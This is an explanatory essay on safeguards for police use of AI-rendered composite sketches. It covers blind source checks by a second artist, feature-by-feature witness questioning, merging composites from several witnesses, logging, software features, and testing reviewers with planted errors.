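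The second artist should not see a suspect's photograph or hear what the first artist thinks of the rendering. To check the final version, they need the list of changes the witness requested, but not the witness's opinion of the face. Withholding this information is the best-supported part of the procedure, although the evidence comes from other kinds of forensic work. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite studies in which knowing a colleague's decision influenced experts in fingerprints, handwriting and ballistics. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, randomly assigned biographies had a similar effect on lay people.

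Telling the second artist to disregard the suspect would be a poor substitute for withholding the information. Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that awareness and willpower do not remove this kind of bias, and that experience can increase it because experienced people have stronger expectations.

Many departments have no second artist, and those that need only a few composites a year have little reason to employ one. But a source check requires only the files, so an artist at a neighbouring or state police force could do it remotely. The witness might have to wait or come back the next day, which is a drawback because memories fade. If nobody suitable is available, the department can publish the drawing without rendering it.

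### Choosing people who can do the check

A department without a second artist could also train another employee, but it should choose that person by testing. *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, by White, Towler and colleagues, is a group of psychologists and legal scholars' 2021 advice to the UK Parliament. It reports that staff who used facial recognition software in their daily work made errors in half of their decisions about which face, if any, in a list of only eight matched the search image.

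People differ greatly in this ability, which is stable and largely genetic, so White and colleagues recommend using validated tests to select staff. Training helps less than selection, and commercial courses often don't work even when trainees rate them highly. People are also poor judges of which faces are difficult, so a volunteer's confidence is not a good reason to appoint them.

*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* advises against selecting people on a single test or letting them select themselves. In that study, people's accuracy did not correlate with their scores on the CFMT+, a test of face memory that researchers often use to find super-recognisers.

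All this research concerns recognising or matching faces, whereas a source check means listing the differences between a pencil drawing and a lifelike rendering. The most transferable advice from White and colleagues is to run tests in-house, using the organisation's own procedures and the kinds of images its staff handle. A department could use a general face-matching test to shortlist reviewers, then test them on drawings and renderings with known differences.

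### Asking the witness about each feature

The witness should first judge each rendering as a whole, because people recognise faces largely as wholes. A 1984 experiment cited by Bruce and colleagues found that instructions that helped people recognise faces made them worse at building composites, and vice versa. A witness who starts by inspecting individual features may therefore lose the overall impression. The artist can first ask what is wrong with each face and how good a likeness it is out of ten, then go through the features.

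For each feature, the witness can answer "right", "wrong" or "I don't know". Without the last option, a witness who never noticed the offender's ears will probably approve the ears in the image because nothing about them looks wrong, and the file will then contain an approval that isn't based on memory. No one seems to have tested an "I don't know" option with composites.

Some witnesses may answer "I don't know" so often that the image seems useless. That answer does little harm when it is about the ears, which the artist can blur or cover with hair. If the witness doesn't know whether the eyes, nose or mouth are right, the image was probably of little use even before the review. The department may still have a usable description of the suspect's build and clothing.

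The artist should record the answers before changing anything. If the witness answers "wrong" for a feature, the artist should take the face off the screen and ask the witness to describe that feature from memory. If they can't, the artist can go back to the drawing or offer a small range of alternatives. The artist shouldn't keep editing until the witness stops objecting, because a witness may stop out of fatigue even if the face is still inaccurate.

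### When there is more than one witness

If several people saw the offender, the police can combine their memories. Bruce and colleagues tested this with 16 volunteers. Each volunteer watched a 30-second video of one of four women and then built a composite of her with the PRO-fit program. The researchers merged the four composites of each woman into one by averaging the positions and shading of the features.

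Other people rated how good a likeness each composite was, and staff and students who knew the women tried to name them. A different group, who did not know the women, tried to find each one in a set of six photographs. Half of the sets did not include her, and for those the correct response was to choose nobody.

| Picture | Likeness (1–10) | Named correctly | Photo sets: correct | Photo sets: chose wrong person |
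|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single composite | 2.3 | 16% | 28% | 68% |
| Best single composite | 5.5 | 22% | 27% | 66% |
| Four merged into one | 5.4 | 28% | 41% | 48% |
| All four shown together | – | 38% | 21% | 75% |

The merged composite was about as good a likeness as the best single one, which is useful because the police can't tell which witness's composite is best. There were only 32 naming attempts for each kind of picture, so the differences in naming could be due to chance. The merged composites did significantly better with the photo sets, but only when compared with the average of the other three kinds. In a later experiment from the same laboratory, people named 17 per cent of single composites, 56 per cent of merged ones and 42 per cent when they saw all four. In an earlier test, giving more weight to composites from more confident witnesses made no difference, so a department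 should not let the surest witness dominate.

Merging works because different witnesses tend to make different mistakes. If each witness's memory of the nose is wrong by about 4 millimetres in a random direction, the average of four memories will typically be wrong by only 4/√4 = 2 millimetres. But if an image generator makes all four noses 3 millimetres too narrow, the average will also be 3 millimetres too narrow. The artist should therefore merge the drawings and render the result once, instead of merging four renderings. Nobody seems to have tested this with hand drawings.

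The calculation also fails if the witnesses have influenced one another, so each should complete a composite separately, before seeing another witness's composite or any AI image. Bruce and colleagues acknowledge that averaging also makes a face more typical and may weaken an unusual feature that only some witnesses noticed.

British guidelines at the time allowed only one witness to each crime to make a composite and kept the others for lineups. That is still sensible when there are only two witnesses, because merging two composites helps less than merging four, and police would lose their only witness who hasn't seen a composite. If there are five or six witnesses, police can merge four composites and still keep someone for the lineup.

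### Keeping a log and being able to say no

The log should contain every face the model produced, including those the artist rejected, along with the prompt, the model version, the time and the names of everyone who saw it. For each change, it should record whether the witness asked for it, the artist made it or the model introduced it. If a witness later picks a man with a moustache from a lineup, investigators can use the log to check whether the moustache came from the witness's description or first appeared in the third rendering.

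With Forensic Sketch AI-rtist, a 2022 prototype, an artist could generate up to four faces at once, then download one and correct it before or while showing it to the witness, according to Forensic Magazine's *AI Software Can Create Suspect Sketches*. The program doesn't record corrections made outside it, so they are easily lost unless the artist writes them down.

The log makes the final decision easier to justify. The person who makes that decision should be free to refuse release, and should not be the artist, who has spent hours on the image and will want to see it used. Reasons to refuse could include a low likeness score from the witness, uncertainty about the eyes or mouth, or a difference from the drawing that the model keeps reintroducing. The department might then release the drawing instead, or only a written description. Nobody has established what score is too low, so departments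 will have to use their judgement until research provides a threshold.

A department should also count how often it rejects an image. If it approves 40 in a row, either the images are unusually good or the review is missing errors.

### What the software should do

Software designed for this work could automate several of these steps. It should lock the original files and save each rendering as a new file. A hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would let a court confirm that the drawing on file is the one the witness approved.

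The software should also mark the parts of a face that the model added without any basis in the drawing. It can outline regions where the drawing has no lines, such as missing ears, and the second artist can mark others. Generating many faces and highlighting where they differ also helps, but it misses any unsupported detail that the model adds every time, like the earlobes. The witness should not see the markings until after judging the face, because they would draw attention to some features and away from others.

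No photograph of a real person should appear while the witness is working on the image, but IdentiFace searches a database after every round and shows the best match. A safer design would keep the search in a separate part of the program that opens only after the department has locked the final image. This may delay an identification if the offender is in the database and the witness would have recognised him, but the police can still put him in a lineup later.

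Finally, every exported copy should carry a label inside the picture, so that removing it requires cropping the image. "Made with AI from a witness's memory. Ears and hairline unknown" might be more useful than "AI-generated". A potential caller would then have less reason to rule out a colleague whose ears don't match the picture. This wording is untested, but an experiment could easily compare it with the usual notice.

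A general-purpose chatbot may have none of these features, but a small department could approximate most of them with a write-protected folder, a written log and a rule against searching early.

### Testing whether the review works

Since open cases can't yield a catch rate, the department has to create test cases in which somebody knows the right answer.

The source check is the easiest part to test, using planted errors like those suggested for the artist's trial. A tester alters one feature in each of 60 renderings that closely follow their drawings, and leaves another 60 unaltered as controls. The reviewer sees all 120 in random order and marks any departures from the drawings. The alterations should range from obvious to slight, since a reviewer who catches a 6-millimetre change may miss one of 2 millimetres. The tester should also recheck any unaltered face the reviewer flags, in case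 the model made a change the tester overlooked.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 60 errors is (1 − m)⁶⁰. With a miss rate of 5 per cent, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, which is unlikely but possible. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. When a test of n cases produces no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence:

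3/60 = 0.05, or 5 per cent

The 3 comes from solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A reviewer who catches all of only 20 planted errors could still have a miss rate of up to about 15 per cent, and lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 300 errors without a miss. The same rule applies to false alarms, so a reviewer who flags none of the 60 controls could still have a false alarm rate of up to 5 per cent. A more realistic reviewer might catch 48 of the 60 errors, or 80 per cent, and the true catch rate would probably lie between about 68 and 88 per cent.

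These limits assume that the errors are independent and resemble those in real work. The department learns less from 60 alterations spread over ten faces than from one alteration in each of 60 faces. Reviewers also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, as Mueller and colleagues' work on border checks suggests, so a test in which half the faces contain errors may overstate how well reviewers catch them in practice.

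Testing the memory check requires witnesses, so participants could watch a staged theft. *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* (Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues, 2025) provides suitable staged videos of 231 people stealing a laptop or tablet, with a separate mugshot of each. The videos last 26 seconds on average and show the thief's face from the front for about three seconds. When 1,584 students took lineup tests shortly after watching, they picked the thief 59 per cent of the time when the thief was present and an innocent person 30 per cent of the time when the thief was absent. The task is therefore neither too easy nor too hard to show whether a better review helps.

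Volunteers could watch a video and return a day or two later to judge a generated face. The researchers would match the face to the mugshot as closely as they could, then alter one feature in the version shown to half the volunteers. Each volunteer should judge only one version of each face, because seeing one might change the memory they need to judge the other.

The researchers would have to count "I don't know" separately. Suppose volunteers flag 24 of 60 altered features, accept 12 as accurate and answer "I don't know" for the other 24. The catch rate is 40 per cent. Leaving out the uncertain answers would raise it to 67 per cent, and volunteers could then improve their scores by answering "I don't know" for every difficult feature.

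Most of the people in the database are young adults, and the viewers don't know them, so it can't provide a naming rate. For each thief, it lists the eight people whom viewers most often confuse with the thief or who look most similar, which would make matching tests demanding. Fitzgerald and colleagues allow only academic research with ethics approval and forbid sharing the images with third parties. A police department would therefore need a university partner, and uploading the mugshots to a commercial chatbot would probably break the rules.

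Researchers should test whether the full procedure improves the finished faces, as well as how many errors it catches, because a witness can notice a wrong nose and replace it with another wrong one. They should assign some volunteers to the full procedure and others to Goodyear's current one, then compare the finished faces with the mugshots. If the full procedure neither produces better likenesses nor stops more of the bad ones, the extra steps aren't worth the delay.

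Planted errors should be used only in training and in studies like these. Adding a false scar to an image in a real session would show whether the witness was paying attention, but the witness might come to remember the scar, and the police may have no other witness. A defence lawyer could also reasonably ask what else the police had planted. In a study, the researchers can tell volunteers afterwards which feature they changed, and no investigation depends on what the volunteers remember.
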